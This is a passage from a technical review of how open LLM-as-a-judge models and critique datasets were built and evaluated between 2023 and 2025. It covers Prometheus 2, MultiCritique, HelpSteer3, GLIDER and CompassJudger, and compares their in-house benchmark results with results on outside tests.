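Here θ_d is the weights of the judge that gives scores, θ_p is the weights of the judge that compares pairs, and α is the share given to θ_d. The team chose a variant called DARE-Linear, which drops a random part of the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy and scales up the rest before combining them. With the smaller base model, plain averaging did nearly as well, with a mean correlation of 0.652 on four scoring tests, compared with 0.660 for DARE-Linear.

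The team built the judges on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The table gives the results for the Mixtral judge. The scoring column averages the correlation between its scores and GPT-4's on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK. The pairwise column averages its agreement with people on three other tests.

| Training of Mixtral 8x7B | Scoring | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 74.6% |
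| Scores only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairs only | not tested | 75.4% |
| Both datasets together | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two judges merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on both datasets together made the judge worse at scoring than training on scores alone, while merging separately trained judges improved both skills. Averaging two models doesn't by itself explain the gain, because when the team merged two scoring judges that differed only in their random seed, the result was slightly worse than a single judge. Kim and colleagues suggest that scoring and comparing are similar enough to combine but different enough to interfere with each other in joint training. They call this their best current interpretation and leave the theory to others.

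Training on the pairs alone improved the larger model little, since it already agreed with people 74.6% of the time without them. The same training raised Mistral 7B's agreement from 64.1% to 72.6%, and merging then added about one point.

The released judges are licensed for commercial use. The Preference Collection is meant for research only, and OpenAI's terms restrict its use, as they do for JudgeLM's data. The collection is also entirely in English, a limit that M-Prometheus addressed in 2025. The judges can only give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B. The paper lists ten-point scales, rankings of five answers and checklists as uses it doesn't cover.

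### In-house and outside tests

According to the abstract of the first Prometheus paper, the model "can assess any given long-form text" with a rubric supplied by the user. Testing that claim requires prompts and answers from outside the Feedback Collection.

One such test, FLASK, has 200 prompts from existing datasets and 2,000 answers by four chatbots, with scores from both people and models. Another, BiGGen Bench, has a format much closer to the training data. *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 765 prompts a criterion with five score descriptions and a reference answer. Eighteen of the co-authors wrote the first examples by hand, GPT-4 added more in the same style, and the co-authors then checked one another's work. The prompts cover 77 tasks, including planning, tool use, safety and working out what other people believe. Human raters graded answers from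 real models.

The table shows the Prometheus 2 paper's results for Prometheus 2 7B and GPT-4 on the three tests. Both judges had a reference answer.

| Test | Scores to match | Prometheus 2 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | Intended scores | 0.882 | 0.753 |
| FLASK | Human scores | 0.545 | 0.679 |
| BiGGen Bench | Human scores | 0.455 | 0.599 |

Part of the drop in correlation comes from noise in the human scores, which lowers GPT-4's correlation too. But Prometheus 2 also goes from leading GPT-4 by 0.13 on its own test to trailing it by 0.13 and 0.14 on the other two. The rubric format can't explain this reversal, since BiGGen Bench uses the same format.

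BiGGen Bench probably inflates the results of judges that learned from GPT-4, because most of its human raters first had to pass a trial in which their scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.6 or more. The low figure for Prometheus 2 is therefore harder to dismiss as a matter of human taste.

Other teams report similar or lower numbers. *GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a smaller judge, reports a correlation of 0.392 for Prometheus 2 7B on BiGGen Bench, close to the 0.403 that the model's developers got without a reference answer. The *GLIDER* figures for FLASK and Feedback Bench match the published ones to three decimals, so they may not be new measurements. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.48 on FLASK and 0.88 on Feedback Bench. In its tests, the judge's scores were off by an average of 0.40 points on Feedback Bench and 0.97 on FLASK, almost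 a full step on a five-point scale.

Deshpande and colleagues report 0.524 on BiGGen Bench for the larger Prometheus 2, while its developers report 0.472. Set-up details clearly affect the results, so a difference of 0.05 between two papers means little. But the gap between 0.88 and the range of 0.39 to 0.55 is far too large for set-up alone to explain.

The judge did even worse on summaries of news articles. Deshpande and colleagues found that the 7B version's scores had correlations of 0.13 to 0.24 with human scores, depending on the criterion. The correlations were 0.17 to 0.27 for Phi-3.5-mini, a general model with about half as many parameters and no special training as a judge.

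Comparisons between answers show the same pattern. Leng and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the label with the two answers shown in both orders. Prometheus 2 7B was correct on 88.8% of pairs in Preference Bench, which its developers made from Feedback Bench, but on only 35.2% in JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively right. GPT-4o mini scored 86.6% on Preference Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench.

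Newer general models had also begun to catch up. On FLASK, Leng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from 2024, and 0.48 for Prometheus 2 7B. The Prometheus results are therefore mainly of historical interest to anyone choosing a judge today. The datasets may still be useful, but developers would need to show that they improve a current model on tests from outside the collection.

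### The team's explanation and its later judge

The gap was already visible in 2023, when the first Prometheus reached 0.86 on Feedback Bench and about 0.47 on the other scoring tests. Kim and colleagues suggested that differences in the prompts caused it. Prompts in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, such as one in which a city planner describes traffic and pollution problems, whereas the other tests tend to ask short questions on topics such as quantum mechanics. This may explain part of the gap, but the figures also measure different things, since only Feedback Bench uses intended scores.

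An experiment in *The BIGGEN BENCH* comes closest to a reply to the later results. The team trained the larger Prometheus 2 further on 50,490 scores that GPT-4 had given after reading finished answers from 66 models. The test used the same prompts as the training data, but the answers came from models that the judge had not seen in training.

The correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.471 to 0.577, close to the 0.597 of the GPT-4 version that supplied the training scores. Familiar prompts may explain some of this gain, but they can't explain the rise in correlation with human scores on FLASK, from 0.555 to 0.649. On Feedback Bench, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.898 to 0.890.

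This is what we would expect if intended scores and artificial faults had limited the judge's performance. But the new data also had more varied prompts and used a newer version of GPT-4 as the teacher, so this isn't a clean test. A fair comparison would train two judges on the same prompts and the same amount of data, one with intended scores and the other with measured scores.

Some of the improvement came from imitating the teacher, GPT-4. On Vicuna Bench, the new judge's correlation with GPT-4 rose from 0.685 to 0.777, but its correlation with Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, fell slightly, from 0.635 to 0.618. On MT-Bench, its correlation with GPT-4 rose from 0.665 to 0.773, while its correlation with Claude 3 Opus barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.619. A test that used GPT-4's scores as the standard would have shown a large gain on both benchmarks.

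## 2023 to 2025: written critiques and corrected answers

A critique can be accurate but too vague to be of much use. "The plan could be more detailed" fits almost any plan, so the writer has to guess what to change. An editor can test a critique by using it to correct the answer. If the correction fixes the fault, the critique was specific enough to act on.

Researchers also use "correction" for a change to the judge's verdict that leaves the answer as it was, for instance when a teacher model rereads its critique and changes a score that doesn't fit it. Here, "corrected answer" means a repaired answer and "corrected verdict" means a repaired judgment.

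### One model in every role

For *SelFee*, Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023) collected 178,000 examples to train a chatbot that improves its own answers. The prompts came from sources such as Alpaca, ShareGPT, and sets of mathematics and programming problems. ChatGPT answered each prompt, criticized its answer and decided whether to revise it. It then criticized any revision in the same way, and continued until it found nothing left to change. For problems with a known solution, ChatGPT was given the solution when it wrote the critique.

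The examples have no criteria, and ChatGPT also decided when an answer was finished. Where it had no known solution to check against, any flaw it missed stayed in the final answer, along with a critique approving that answer.

Including corrected answers in the training data also didn't guarantee specific critiques. The Shepherd paper, from a rival project, tested SelFee and found that its critiques were often vague and that it sometimes answered the question instead of criticizing the answer.

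### Critiques from forums and paid experts

For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) took critiques from replies to answers on Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums. They looked for replies with phrases such as "incorrect" or "you're right", and for replies after which the author edited the answer. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if it had more net upvotes than the answer. Some noise remained, such as a published training example that tells the author of an answer about Internet Explorer that they are "obviously wrong" and ends by asking someone to kill the browser.

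An edit is good evidence that the author found the reply worth acting on. The team used edits only to select critiques, so its training examples contain a question, an answer and a critique, but not the edited answer.

The team also bought 1,317 critiques from expert reviewers at $8 each. The reviewers saw a correct answer beside the faulty one and looked for listed types of error, but the training examples contain no criteria. In one example, a recipe for modelling clay calls for "baking power". The reviewer wrote that the ingredient should be baking soda and that "baking power" was probably a typo for baking powder. This critique gives enough information to fix the recipe, but the example doesn't include a corrected version.

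UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset by Cui and colleagues, is much larger. GPT-4 scored its answers on fixed aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and wrote critiques of them. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put its size at 257,000 answers and list it as having no criteria, presumably because the aspects are the same for every prompt. UltraFeedback has no corrected answers.

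### Corrected verdicts

*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) used corrected verdicts to build its training data. GPT-4 first critiqued and scored answers using reference answers that people had checked and revised where necessary. It then turned these critiques into three other kinds of example: scores without a reference, comparisons with one, and comparisons without one. When GPT-4 removed the reference, it had to check that the verdict still matched the rewritten explanation and change the verdict if it didn't. The final dataset had about 35,800 examples, none of which gave the judge a separate criterion.

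The team had GPT-4 produce comparisons without a reference in two ways, removing the reference either before or after combining two critiques, and discarded the 7.7% of pairs on which the verdicts differed. Without this filter, the trained judge's agreement with people fell from 70.6% to 66.1% on comparisons with references, and from 58.8% to 57.4% on those without. The filter can't catch every error, because both methods start from the same GPT-4 critiques.

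When Ke and colleagues removed the explanations from the training data, agreement on comparisons with references fell by ten points, to 60.2%. Auto-J's verdicts, by contrast, were as good without explanations.

The team then tested whether the critiques were useful for revising answers. ChatGPT revised its own answers using critiques from different models, and GPT-4 scored the results out of 10. The original answers averaged 6.39. Revisions averaged 6.53 with CritiqueLLM's critiques, 6.55 with GPT-4's and 6.30 with ChatGPT's own.

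The effect of critiques varied widely by category. CritiqueLLM's critiques raised scores on professional knowledge from 5.82 to 6.77, but lowered them on mathematics and logical reasoning. GPT-4's critiques lowered logical reasoning scores even more, from 5.32 to 4.46. When the team examined CritiqueLLM's failures, it found critiques that misjudged the reasoning in the original answer. Following a wrong critique can turn a good answer into a bad one, so corrected answers need checking too.

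### Four critics and a merged critique

Lan and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by asking several models to criticize the same answer. Their dataset, MultiCritique, has 10,700 prompts from 123 types of task, with three answers of different quality to each prompt, or 32,100 in all. GPT-4 wrote criteria for each prompt, giving each criterion a name, a description and a level of importance. It also wrote a description of the task and, except for mathematics and code, a reference answer.

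GPT-4, Claude Instant and two open models then listed faults independently. Each entry gave the fault's location, description, criterion and severity, along with a suggested revision. GPT-4 reviewed all the entries, dropped or repaired the bad ones, merged the rest and scored the answer. The whole process cost about 29 cents per answer.

To compare datasets, the team trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each one. The first two result columns show how closely the trained model's scores correlated with human scores and how GPT-4 rated its critiques out of 10. For the revision column, a larger model rewrote the answers using the critiques, and GPT-4 rated the rewrites out of 10. The last column shows the trained model's F1 score, out of 100, for telling right answers from wrong ones on reasoning problems.

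| Training data | Answers or pairs judged | Correlation | Critiques | Revisions | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 0.39 | 3.73 | 3.32 | 24.7 |
| Auto-J | 4,400 | 0.45 | 3.56 | 3.47 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 257,000 | 0.53 | 4.42 | 3.54 | 58.7 |
| Feedback Collection | 100,000 | 0.33 | 2.54 | 4.57 | 49.8 |
| MultiCritique | 32,100 | 0.58 | 5.71 | 5.78 | 75.2 |

MultiCritique comes first in every column, although two of the other datasets are far larger. The comparison is unfair to the Feedback Collection, because the tests didn't supply the criterion and reference answer that its judges normally receive, so the team rearranged the data to make the judge write its own. Even so, the Feedback Collection judge's critiques led to better revisions than those learned from Auto-J or UltraFeedback. GPT-4 rated these same critiques lowest, which suggests that a grader's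 rating of a critique is a poor guide to how much it improves a revision.

Merging the critiques explains little of MultiCritique's lead over UltraFeedback. In a separate test, a model trained on the merged critiques got a critique rating of 5.17, and one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone got 5.07. GPT-4 also wrote UltraFeedback's critiques, so most of the lead probably comes from other differences, such as the list format, the extra information about each task or the choice of answers.

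Leaving the criteria out of training lowered the critique rating from 5.71 to 5.46 but raised the revision rating from 5.78 to 6.17. Lan and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

### Revisions as a filter

MultiCritique also includes 19,700 pairs of critiques, one better than the other, for reinforcement learning. GPT-4's review of the entries gave a first ranking. To check it, four small models each rewrote the answer eight times with each critique, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored the 32 rewrites per critique. For mathematics, the team checked the final result instead. A pair stayed in the dataset only if the higher-ranked critique also led to better rewrites. Using several models makes it less likely that one that rewrites poorly will distort the test.

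Reinforcement learning on critique pairs filtered using corrected answers raised the critique rating from 5.71 to 6.07, whereas training on unfiltered pairs lowered it to 4.84. This is the clearest evidence from these projects that corrected answers can improve a judge's training data. However, the corrected answers were used only for filtering, so the training examples contain the two critiques but not the corrected answers.

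### HelpSteer3, with critiques and edits by people

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had people write both the critiques and the corrected answers. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators and barred them from using language models. The annotators wrote up to three critiques for each of 81,642 answers. Each critique is 2 to 10 sentences long and opens by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful.

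A separate group of annotators edited 14,461 answers by following the critiques, and summarized their changes. The team left out answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, since these needed no repair, and answers that most had called not helpful, since these needed a complete rewrite.

In a complete example on the dataset card for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, a user who has been asking about databases asks for an explanation of "product purchase patterns for airlines with example". The answer consists of eight database queries, such as one for each airline's monthly revenue, with almost no explanation.

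Two of the three critiques fault the answer for never explaining the patterns, and one of these lists booking times, preferred destinations and class of service as missing. The third describes the answer as mostly helpful but notes that the date functions in the queries might not work in other database systems.

The edited answer describes six patterns, including all three that the critique named, gives a query for each, and replaces the date functions. A reader can trace each change to a critique, but couldn't if the critiques had only called the answer "partially helpful".

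However, the edit introduces new faults. The word "Conclusion" is in the code of the last query by mistake. Another query uses a date function that PostgreSQL, a common database system, doesn't have, despite the compatibility across systems claimed in the summary of changes.

Human critiques can also be wrong. In another example on the card, an annotator complains that a program doesn't reverse the order of the words or enforce a limit of 20 words, although it does both.

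### Good and bad edits

Some early editors ignored the critiques and changed what they personally disliked. The team looked into these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. It had many of the answers edited again and kept both versions, which produced 3,274 pairs of good and bad edits.

"Good" here means only that the edit follows the critiques. In one case, a chatbot says that an American company, Power Gum LLC, makes a chewing gum called Power Gum, and the user replies "No". One critique explains that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The "good" edit adds the fishing product but repeats the claim about the American company. In the "bad" edit, the chatbot admits it doesn't know who makes the gum. A judge trained to prefer "good" edits would learn to reward edits that follow the critiques, even when the other edit is more honest.

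The pairs were useful for training an editor model. After supervised fine-tuning on the edits, the model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques identified clear faults. The team suspects that copying was an easy way to match human edits, which keep much of the original text, so it added unchanged answers as another kind of bad edit. Reinforcement learning on these comparisons stopped the copying.

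### What the edits achieved

HelpSteer3 trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write critiques and another to edit answers. The table shows their effect on answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an open model that was strong at the time. Arena Hard has difficult prompts, many about programming, and AlpacaEval has easy ones. GPT-4 models judged the answers on both tests. The margin of error on Arena Hard is about ±1.5 points.

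| Treatment of the answers | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| The model criticizes and edits its own answers | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained editor, no critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, before reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained critic and editor, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

The fairest test of the critiques compares the trained editor with and without them, before reinforcement learning. The critiques raised its score by 1.9 points on the difficult prompts of Arena Hard and lowered it by 3.0 on the easy ones. The 1.9-point gain and the full system's 2.0-point gain on Arena Hard are both only slightly larger than the margin of error on a single score, so chance may explain part of them. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, gained much more, rising from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard.

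The team estimated that out of ten critiques the trained critic wrote of an answer, only about two contained a suggestion the editor could use. Many of the others only described the answer's quality. Generating more critiques and picking those with words such as "however" and "lack" raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

People confirmed the direction of the effect in a small test of a version that generated many critiques and answers. On 44 prompts, they preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times.

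Smaller critic and editor models, with eight billion parameters each, lowered the Arena Hard scores of both the small and the large model whose answers they edited.

All these figures measure the quality of the edited answers. None of the projects trained the same judge with and without corrected answers to see whether its verdicts improved.

### Datasets with corrected answers

| Dataset | Who wrote the critiques | Who wrote the corrected answers | Size | Criteria |
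|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelFee | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 178,000 examples | None |
| Shepherd | Forum users and paid experts | None included | 1,317 expert critiques, plus forum data | None |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | None included | 257,000 answers | Fixed aspects |
| CritiqueLLM | GPT-4 | None included, but GPT-4 corrected verdicts | 35,800 examples | None |
| MultiCritique | Four models, merged by GPT-4 | None included | 32,100 answers | Written for each prompt |
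| HelpSteer3 | People | People | 81,642 answers criticized, 14,461 edited | None |

Of these six datasets, only SelFee and HelpSteer3 contain corrected answers, and neither connects them to a rubric with score descriptions. HelpSteer3's five levels of helpfulness can serve as a scale, but its examples don't include a criterion or a description of each level. The Feedback Collection has score descriptions, but its reference answers were written before the weaker answers and don't show how to fix a particular fault.

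HelpSteer3 is probably the easiest of the six to extend, because its licence (CC-BY-4.0) allows commercial use and the team kept ChatGPT's answers out of the data. *RLBFF* (2025) converts HelpSteer3's critiques into principles that an answer either fulfils or doesn't. The same method could attach yes/no criteria to the edited answers, but someone would still have to write the score descriptions.

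## 2024 to mid-2025: more tasks, more criteria and larger collections

By early 2024, there were several open judges, each of which did well on its own team's test. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four of them on one another's tests. They concluded that each judge was in effect a classifier for the task in its training data and couldn't serve as a general replacement for GPT-4. They also doubted that training on more judging data would fix this. Over the next 16 months, other teams nonetheless trained judges on more scenarios, more criteria and much larger collections.

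### Four judges on one another's tests

The four judges were PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. PandaLM and JudgeLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer at a time, and Auto-J does both. The team adapted two of the judges to the other format. Prometheus compared two answers by scoring each one, and the higher score won. JudgeLM scored a single answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

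The first three result columns show how often each judge matched the label on pairs. The last shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the intended scores on Prometheus's test, for rubrics that weren't in Prometheus's training data.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 79.0% | 71.0% | 46.6% | 0.610 |
| PandaLM 7B | 65.2% | 67.6% | 40.0% | 0.386 |
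| Auto-J 13B | 72.9% | 71.5% | 54.6% | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 | 85.3% | 78.7% | 56.3% | 0.743 |

JudgeLM and Auto-J both beat PandaLM on its own test, so a model that judges pairs can also do well on another team's pairs. Changing the format hurt performance more. Without the workaround, Prometheus matched the label on only 16.2% of Auto-J's pairs, fewer than if it had always answered "tie". JudgeLM's correlation on Prometheus's test fell from 0.610 to 0.384.

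The judges did worst on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, though it may read well. On its four adversarial parts, the judges chose the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

To support the claim about classifiers, the team trained three new models on each judge's data. One was a seven-billion-parameter chat model that wrote its verdict as text. Another was the same model with an output layer that only picks a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, an older kind of model about 20 times smaller that doesn't generate text. The ability to write text added almost nothing to the accuracy of the verdicts. On JudgeLM's test, the models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. DeBERTa fell behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the inputs were too long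 for it. On Prometheus's test, the three models' scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had few independent tests and did no manual checks. They also don't report how the chat models performed before being trained as judges, so the study can't show whether the training made the judges narrow or whether small models from 2023 were already too weak for LLMBar. The doubt about more data is an opinion they didn't test.

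Other tests also show some of this narrowness. Leng and colleagues asked CritiqueLLM, which had learned a ten-point scale, to score answers from 1 to 3. Its scores were off by an average of 3.05 points because it kept giving scores above 3.

### Scenario criteria that stay in the prompt

The Auto-J team had removed the criteria from the judge's input, so users couldn't change them. Two later teams also wrote criteria for each scenario but kept them in the input.

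In *EasyJudge*, Li and Sun (2024) defined 50 scenarios with 8 to 10 criteria each, using 134 different criteria in total (their introduction gives 139). The criteria cover basic quality, style, content and format. They took 15,000 prompts from public datasets, sorted them with a classifier, and had GPT-4 write more for scenarios with too few. More than ten open models answered the prompts. GPT-4 then scored the answers on each criterion and gave reasons.

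Li and Sun trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs of answers and another on 10,000 single answers, then merged the two models, as the Prometheus 2 team had done. They also used two techniques from JudgeLM: swapping the order of the answers in a pair and leaving the reference answer out of some training examples. Users of the tool can pick a scenario or choose from 40 criteria.

The published tests give little evidence of whether the criteria helped. EasyJudge matched the human label on 71.8% of PandaLM's pairs, compared with 71.5% for Auto-J, a difference of about four pairs. On Prometheus's test, its correlation was 0.679, above JudgeLM's 0.610 but well below the 0.869 that Huang and colleagues measured for Prometheus. EasyJudge also had a newer base model than the judges it beat, and Li and Sun didn't train a version without criteria.

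*Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Themis, a judge that Alibaba Cloud offers as a service. It has only 10 scenarios, such as translation, role-playing and mathematics, and 81 criteria, which people and a language model took turns revising. The prompt lists a scenario's criteria in order of importance and describes each score from 1 to 5 in general terms. For example, a 3 means the strengths outweigh the weaknesses. With fewer scenarios to tell apart, the team's classifier chose the right one for 93.1% of test prompts. Auto-J's classifier did so for 72.6%, though the tests were different.

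(An unrelated judge from 2024, by Xinyu Hu and others, is also called Themis. It scores single answers by criteria that the user can set, and it learned partly from pairs of better and worse judgments.)

The Alibaba team generated its prompts instead of collecting them, so that it could produce prompts for any scenario as needed. For seven scenarios, a model wrote questions based on Wikipedia passages. This worked poorly for mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, so for these a model acted as an examiner, given a subject, an audience and a difficulty level. Five models answered the resulting 21,974 prompts, and GPT-4 judged some of the answers. After balancing the scores, the team had 14,010 training examples, including 3,803 pairs in both orders.

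In an early version, 56% of the training scores were 4, and the judge gave far too many 4s. Removing some of the examples scored 4 to balance the data reduced the judge's average error from 1.07 to 0.91 points.

The team tested Themis on 3,393 human-scored answers to real user prompts. A score that matched the human one counted as 1, and a score one point off counted as 0.25. Themis averaged 0.559, compared with 0.366 for the 14-billion-parameter model it started from and 0.595 for GPT-4, its teacher. Auto-J gave no valid results with the Themis prompt, and CritiqueLLM gave valid results for only about 70% of the answers, which supports Huang and colleagues' conclusions about the older judges.

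Themis had a milder form of the same problem, because every training example used the same wording and the same five-point scale. When customers asked for their own criteria and scales, the team varied its existing examples without collecting new GPT-4 verdicts. It paraphrased the criteria into more than 2,400 variants, dropped some criteria at random and recalculated the overall score, and converted scores to other scales. Agreement on the team's two tests rose slightly, from 0.577 to 0.586 and from 0.569 to 0.581.

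### When more examples did not help

To test how much each scenario contributes, Hu and colleagues also trained ten judges, each on 800 examples from one scenario, and tested each on all ten scenarios. Every judge beat the untrained model overall. Professional writing examples improved verdicts in every scenario, but training on translation or programming examples made a judge worse at that same scenario. The team attributes these declines to flaws in GPT-4's judgments.

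Adding more data didn't reliably help either. With randomly chosen examples, performance was best with 800, the smallest number tested. A well-chosen mixture of 800 examples scored 0.396 on the team's combined measure, almost the same as the 0.401 from using all 14,010.

The team then chose examples by a measure called instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

IFD = L(A|Q) / L(A)

Here Q is the judge's input, A is GPT-4's written judgment, and L measures how badly a model predicts A, with or without Q. A high ratio means the input does little to help the model predict the judgment. The team found that such examples were usually hard to judge. It favoured them but dropped the most extreme ones, which may be wrong. With this method, performance kept rising up to 3,200 examples and reached 0.410.

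The gain over 0.401 is small, and it may be smaller on new data because the team chose the mixture using the same tests. The more useful result is that the team could remove over three-quarters of the examples without any loss. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' doubt about simply adding data, at least when all of it comes from one teacher using one prompt.

### GLIDER's synthetic rubrics

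Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI, a company that sells evaluation tools, varied nearly every part of GLIDER's training examples. They listed 183 criteria and 685 subject areas, from cryptography to music therapy. A script picked a criterion and a subject at random, along with a length, a scale (0–1, 1–3 or 1–5) and a score. It also selected the text to judge, which could be a model's answer, a user's question or a background document. The labels for these texts varied too.

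Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an example to fit, with a specific criterion, a description of each score, the text to be judged and the reasons for its score. It also wrote a wrong score with bad reasons, as a counterexample for a second stage of training. The team chose Llama partly for its open licence.

As in the Feedback Collection, the score came first and the model wrote a text to match it. GLIDER added a review step that Prometheus lacked, in which Llama reread each finished example and corrected the score and reasons if they seemed wrong. Because Llama had also written the examples, it may have missed its own mistakes.

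The team then removed 18,258 examples, 14.6% of those generated, leaving about 107,000. The reasons it lists are duplicates, scores that weren't whole numbers, and stray formatting or symbols in the rubrics, so the 14.6% isn't an estimate of how many verdicts were wrong.

A better estimate comes from three annotators who checked 100 of the remaining examples. They judged the score the best choice in 87% of cases and the rubric unambiguous in 88%. If the sample is typical, about one label in eight is wrong or debatable. The team also added 11,200 examples from eight public datasets, some with human labels.

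GLIDER has 3.8 billion parameters. The table shows its correlation with human scores on two outside tests, compared with the model it started from and with Prometheus 2.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 0.294 | 0.331 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.392 | 0.545 |
| GLIDER without highlights | 0.490 | 0.570 |
| GLIDER | 0.604 | 0.615 |

The highlights list the words in the judged text that most affected the score. The judge writes them between its reasons and the score. Leaving them out of the training data lowered both correlations, possibly because writing them forces the judge to refer back to the text before scoring.

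GLIDER's scores also began as intended scores, yet its training carried over to outside tests, which complicates the explanation that intended scores held Prometheus back. The second reading may have fixed many bad labels, or the variety of formats and subjects may matter more than clean labels. Deshpande and colleagues didn't test the second reading or the variety by itself, and they didn't train a version with fewer than 183 criteria or 685 subjects, so the effects of these choices haven't been measured.

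One published failure shows the limits of synthetic rubrics. When GLIDER was used to check a Turkish text for misinformation, it criticized the text for lacking evidence, although the text was only a question about whether a medicine is given to children under 11. The team attributes this to training examples whose criteria always spelled out every case, and advises users to write their criteria the same way.

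### Pooling existing datasets

Other teams reused existing verdicts. Vu and others built FLAMe (2024), a 24-billion-parameter judge, by supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of human verdicts. Deshpande and colleagues report that the collection covers 102 tasks. Such a collection contains many formats and standards of quality, so no single format or standard can dominate.

Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) gathered about two million candidate examples at the Shanghai AI Laboratory for *CompassJudger-1*. These examples included the data from PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and UltraFeedback, and "reward data", which are pairs of answers with one marked as preferred and no explanation. Many of the older verdicts came from ChatGPT, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B judge those examples again. After the team balanced the subjects and added ordinary chat data, the final set had about 900,000 entries.

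The team varied the share of reward data and measured the effect on a seven-billion-parameter judge. RewardBench only requires the judge to pick the better answer, while the team's own JudgerBench also tests whether it can follow a required format.

| Share of reward data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.810 | 0.633 |
| 50% | 0.823 | 0.665 |
| 66% | 0.831 | 0.697 |
| 75% | 0.833 | 0.612 |
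| 83% | 0.834 | 0.438 |

Anyone who looked only at RewardBench would have kept adding reward data while the judge lost its other skills. Huang and colleagues described this overfitting, and here it comes from too many examples that ask only for a choice.

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, tightened the checks on training data. Qwen2.5-72B again replaced old judgments, but the team kept a new one only if its verdict matched the human label. For reward data, the model wrote several judgments of each pair, and the team kept those that reached the known verdict. Accuracy on the difficult pairs in JudgeBench rose from 46.0% for the first seven-billion-parameter judge to 63.1% for the second. The training method also changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the cleaner data alone, but removing the filtered reward data clearly weakened the judge.

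For *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) wrote a rubric by hand for each dataset in their pool, keeping the original annotator instructions where they could find them. This added criteria to existing labels that had lacked them, although every example in a dataset shares the same rubric. Llama 3.1 70B then judged each example 20 times, and the team counted judgments that matched the label as good and the rest as bad. They used this method, with some variations, to build 680,000 pairs of good and bad outputs.

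Most of the improvement came from training that included the bad outputs. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.3% on seven pairwise tests. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the good outputs, raised this to 73.2%. Adding direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the good output over the bad one, raised it to 80.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 76.8%. For most of these tests, the team ran each judge with the answers in both orders and reported the better result, which inflates the scores of judges with position bias.

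The Salesforce judges also learned to answer yes/no questions about single answers. On two tests of this, the smallest judge averaged 85.4% and the untrained model 82.4%. Auto-J, Prometheus 2 7B and the 2024 Themis all scored between 43% and 50%. Their base models were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but these three had only learned to score or compare answers and clearly struggled with yes/no questions.

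Deshpande and colleagues report a correlation of 0.231 for GPT-4o-mini on BiGGen Bench, but the Salesforce results from Wang and colleagues put it at 0.60. GLIDER's lead over GPT-4o-mini on this test is therefore probably due to how GPT-4o-mini was prompted.

### Praetor: criteria for every prompt

Leng and colleagues generated separate criteria for each prompt instead of using a shared list for each scenario. They argued that prompts of the same type can need different standards. For example, an article about AI's effect on society has to be factually correct, but a poem about autumn doesn't. Originality helps in a travel plan for Shangri-La but matters little when someone asks for recommendations from a classic collection of Tang poems.

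The prompts came from 11 public sources, nine Chinese and two English. Qwen2.5-72B removed poor prompts and sorted the rest into 9 task types with 68 subtypes, including sentiment analysis and resignation letters. Twelve models of different strengths wrote the answers.

GLM-4-Air, a closed Chinese model, wrote two to four criteria for each prompt under a guideline with three levels:

| Level | What the criteria cover | Number of criteria |
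|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the answer does what the user asked | 1 |
| 2 | Whether it is correct and reasonable | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Whether people would like its style and format | 0 or 1 |

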